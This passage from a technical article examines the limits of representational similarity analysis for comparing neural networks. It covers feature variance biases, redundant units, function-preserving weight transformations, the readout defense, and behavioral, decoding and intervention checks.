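Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on pairs of features of varying difficulty, with five copies of the network for each pair, and compared the networks using Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even features matched each other less well than each matched a network that computed only simple features. Cosine distance gave similar results.

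The bias doesn't always favor simple features, so researchers can't easily correct for it. A feature present in 10% of the training data took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half. In transformers that gave several answers in sequence, features reported earlier tended to take up more variance near the output. In one vision task, color took up more variance than shape in convolutional networks without shortcut connections between layers, while shape took up more in ResNets, which have such connections, even though both learned color first.

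### Repeated units and a core geometry

More recent theory adds a second way for equivalent networks to get low scores. *Contravariance Theory* points out that two networks can contain the same kinds of units but different numbers of copies of each. Copying every unit equally doesn't change the score, as the section on invariances explained, but copying only some units can lower it. Nine copies of model A's first unit have the same effect on distances as tripling that unit's activations, so the score with the original again drops to 0.886. The network's output stays the same if the next layer gives each copy a ninth of the original weight.

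The paper's remedy is to split each table of similarities into a "core" that reflects what the task requires and a part that comes from redundancy, such as repeated units. The redundant part can be large enough to dominate an ordinary RSA score, but several procedures can remove it before the comparison.

The paper also gives a reason for optimism by proving that, under certain conditions, networks that solve a hard enough task with no redundant units must resemble each other closely, even unit by unit. Harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways. But the paper acknowledges that it is an open question whether real networks and brains have few enough redundant units for the result to apply. Large language models often have redundant units, so it would be risky to assume that the theorem applies to them.

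The theory also predicts that, among well-trained networks, linear regression tracks behavior better than RSA does. Bo and colleagues found the opposite, but they included untrained models, to which the theory doesn't apply. Repeating their comparison with only well-trained models would show which explanation is right.

### When one function allows many geometries

Two networks can give identical outputs for every input and still have almost any RSA score with each other. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved this for two-layer linear networks in *Not all solutions are created equal*. Such a network computes hidden activations h = W₁x from an input x, and then an output y = W₂h. If W₁ is replaced with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the output is W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x, which still equals W₂W₁x, but the hidden activations change from h to Qh.

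For example, two networks could each have to output their two input values unchanged, with model A's four activation vectors as the inputs. Network 1 copies the input values into its hidden layer. Network 2 computes h₁ = 8x₁ − 7x₂ and h₂ = x₂, then recovers the input values with y₁ = (h₁ + 7h₂)/8 and y₂ = h₂.

| Stimulus | Input | Hidden layer of network 1 | Hidden layer of network 2 | Output of both |
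|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Dog | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (8, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Car | (4, 3) | (4, 3) | (11, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Truck | (4, 5) | (4, 5) | (−3, 5) | (4, 5) |

In network 1, cat and dog are the closest pair, followed by car and truck. In network 2, dog and car are the closest pair, and car and truck are the farthest apart. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of hidden-layer distances is −0.14, although the networks' outputs are indistinguishable.

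Two networks can also compute different functions even though their hidden layers have an RSA score of 1. For example, a third network could have the same first layer as network 1 but output only x₂.

A network can also move smoothly from the weights of network 1 to those of network 2 without its output ever changing, while its RSA score with network 1 falls from 1 to −0.14. When Braun and colleagues simulated random walks of this kind, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks being compared computed the same function.

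### Constraints that fix the distances

The drift stops if the weights have to meet a further condition, such as having the smallest possible sum of squares. In the example, W₂ has to undo W₁. If W₁ stretches some direction by a factor s, then W₂ has to shrink it by s, and together they contribute s² + 1/s² to the sum. This is smallest when s = 1, so the best W₁ doesn't stretch anything. It can only rotate or reflect the inputs, which leaves all Euclidean distances unchanged, so any two solutions that meet the condition have an RSA score of 1 with each other. Network 1 meets it, with a sum of 4. Network 2 has a sum of about 116.

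Another condition is to minimize the squared hidden activations plus the squared weights of the second layer. Braun and colleagues show that this makes the output as robust as possible to suitably scaled random noise in the weights. An error in W₂ is multiplied by the hidden activations, and an error in W₁ is multiplied by W₂, so keeping the activations and W₂ small limits the effect of both errors. This condition also fixes a unique set of distances, but they differ from those that the smallest weights produce, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 between the two sets in the example. Two networks can therefore compute the same function, each with its distances fully determined, and still score below 1.

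Some other plausible pressures don't determine the distances at all. Accuracy on new data and robustness to input noise depend only on the product W₂W₁, and many different hidden layers give the same product.

These proofs cover only linear networks, but nonlinear networks have this freedom too. Braun and colleagues trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits. They adjusted it until its hidden activations for 1,024 images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before. Changes that preserve the output exactly, such as adding units that later layers ignore, also produced distances between activations that had little to do with digits. Most of the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the original when the researchers added noise to their weights, which fits the linear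 theory.

Ordinary training doesn't aim to produce an elephant, so this example shows what is possible rather than what is common. Training often favors small weights, through an explicit penalty or as a side effect of gradient descent, and that should limit the drift. The best evidence about a particular kind of network again comes from retrained copies. If the copies match each other closely, training has apparently fixed the distances, and a low score with a different network is informative. Otherwise, a low score is weak evidence about whether the two networks compute the same thing.

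### The defense: distances describe what a readout can extract

Defenders of RSA can accept all of these examples and still argue that distances are worth comparing. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen treat the distances as a summary of what every possible linear readout could extract from a layer. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the units, which is about what a single neuron could compute from the neurons that feed into it. The link to distances takes a few steps:

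1. A readout with weights w gives the value wᵀxⱼ for stimulus j. Split w into a weighted sum of the stimulus vectors, Σᵢαᵢxᵢ, and a remainder perpendicular to all of them.
2. The remainder contributes nothing to the value for any stimulus.
3. The value is therefore Σᵢαᵢxᵢᵀxⱼ, which depends on the layer only through the inner products between stimuli.
4. Classical scaling recovers those inner products from the Euclidean distances, apart from a shift of the whole cloud of points, and a constant added to the readout can make up for that.

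If two layers have exactly the same Euclidean distances between these stimuli, linear readouts can extract the same information about the stimuli from either layer, even if the layers have different widths.

The distances also determine how accurately readouts can distinguish stimuli when the units are noisy. Suppose that every unit has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The best readout can then tell two equally likely stimuli apart 69% of the time if the distance between them is σ, 84% if it is 2σ and 98% if it is 4σ. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen state that the distances determine this accuracy only if the noise is equally strong in every direction and for every stimulus, and its distribution is known. The crossnobis distance, described earlier, helps to meet these conditions in brain data.

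The guarantee holds only when the distances are identical. A Spearman correlation of 0.6 doesn't provide a weaker version of it, and even with a correlation of 1, the distances can differ greatly in size. The argument also fails for correlation distance, which doesn't preserve enough information.

### How far the defense goes

The readout argument applies only to the stimuli in the set, so it doesn't justify inferring shared features from similar distances. On images with a well-placed pixel, readouts from the pixel network and the ordinary network could separate the categories about equally well, but without the pixel, the pixel network's accuracy was near chance. Both layers support similar readouts on images with the pixel, but that isn't what most people mean by seeing the same things.

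The argument is stronger when the features have unequal variance. If a hard feature has a ninth of an easy feature's variance, its two values are only a third as far apart. Enough noise to lower accuracy on the easy feature to 99.9% would lower accuracy on the hard one to 84%. A low RSA score between two networks that favor different features therefore reflects a real difference in which features noise would destroy first. But most trained networks have no such noise, and a readout could recover both features perfectly from either network, so the difference may have little effect on what the networks do.

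The same reasoning applies to networks 1 and 2. They compute the same function, but their score of −0.14 would be a poor guide to that. RSA detected a difference in how they implement the function, and one network is much more sensitive to errors in its weights.

The defenders also argue that RSA was designed to choose between explicit models. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen describe it as a way to decide which of several networks, all able to do a task, best predicts the activity in a brain area. A high score then means that one model predicted the activity better than its rivals, but doesn't prove that it shares the brain's mechanism. Dujmović and colleagues accept testing an RDM built from a clear hypothesis, such as one based on brightness, but they object to using a complex network as the hypothesis because nobody can list the features that its distances depend on.

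Dujmović and colleagues suggested in an earlier version of their paper that RSA is sound for rejecting models, even if it can mislead when selecting them. They reasoned that any correct model of a brain must reproduce its similarity structure. That is true if "correct" includes the geometry of the hidden layer. But a researcher who wanted only to know which model computes the same function could wrongly reject network 2 as a model of network 1. Rejection is safer when there is evidence, for example from retrained copies, that the function or the training largely determines the distances.

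### Is a shared geometry a shared mechanism?

Some disagreements about RSA are about what "representation" means. Holists hold that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations in the same system. Two systems with the same distances between their representations are then similar by definition, which fits Edelman's slogan that representation is representation of similarities. Externalists hold that a representation's meaning depends on what it responds to in the world. A unit that responds to a pixel and a unit that responds to ships then have different meanings, even if their distances to other representations in their own systems are the same.

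Dujmović and colleagues think most neuroscientists and psychologists implicitly hold the externalist view, because they want to know how a system turns its input into a response. They also note that many authors use "similar representations" only as shorthand for similar distances. But scores can change with the stimulus set, so even a holist has to deal with two systems being similar on one set of images and dissimilar on another.

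Grujičić, in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that RSA can't establish a shared mechanism even on its own terms. On her account of explanation, a model explains how the brain does something if the model's parts correspond to parts of the brain's mechanism and the dependencies between them correspond to causal relations in the brain. RSA requires the researcher to choose a distance. In her view, correlation and Euclidean distance pick out different mechanisms, and the method provides no way to determine which of them matters for recognizing objects.

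The choice of distance measure can change a score a lot, as it did for Mehrer and colleagues' retrained classifiers. The readout argument is a reason to prefer Euclidean or crossnobis distances for questions about linear readout, but it doesn't show that the brain or the network actually uses such a readout. A single table of distances also can't show which activations cause which others, which is half of what this account of mechanism requires.

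### Evidence that would close the gap

The easiest check to add to a similarity score is a comparison of the networks' behavior. In the pixel experiments, testing accuracy on images without the pixel immediately revealed the difference. The test stimuli need to separate the candidate features, because networks that use different features can give the same answers on an ordinary test set. Matching behavior still doesn't establish matching internals, since networks 1 and 2 differ internally but give the same answer to every possible input. Adding noise to their weights and measuring the errors would distinguish them.

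Decoding tests whether a particular feature is present. The researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the feature from each network's activations, then tests it on new stimuli in which the feature varies independently of the others. If two networks both compute the hard feature, decoding would find it in both, even where it contributes almost nothing to the distances. But decoding doesn't show that a network uses the feature. Lampinen and colleagues could decode the easy feature from the next-to-last layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

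Interventions directly test whether a network uses the information it represents, and Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen name them as the way to check that a brain area's information contributes to behavior. Lampinen and colleagues tried a simple version in one of their networks, estimating how the activations differ when a feature is present and when it is absent, then adding or subtracting a multiple of that difference for each stimulus. Shifting the activations along the easy feature's direction flipped all the answers about that feature and none about the hard one, and shifting them along the hard feature's direction did the reverse unless the shift was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller shift, as its smaller variance would suggest.

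The same test works for two networks of different widths, because the researcher finds a separate direction in each network and compares only the effects. For example, to check whether two language models both use negation, a researcher could write sentences in which negation varies independently of length and vocabulary, find the negation direction in each model, and see whether shifting activations along it changes the answers to the same questions. If it does in both, the models share a feature that affects their answers. They might still compute that feature differently, so showing that they use the same mechanism would also require intervening on the earlier layers that produce it.
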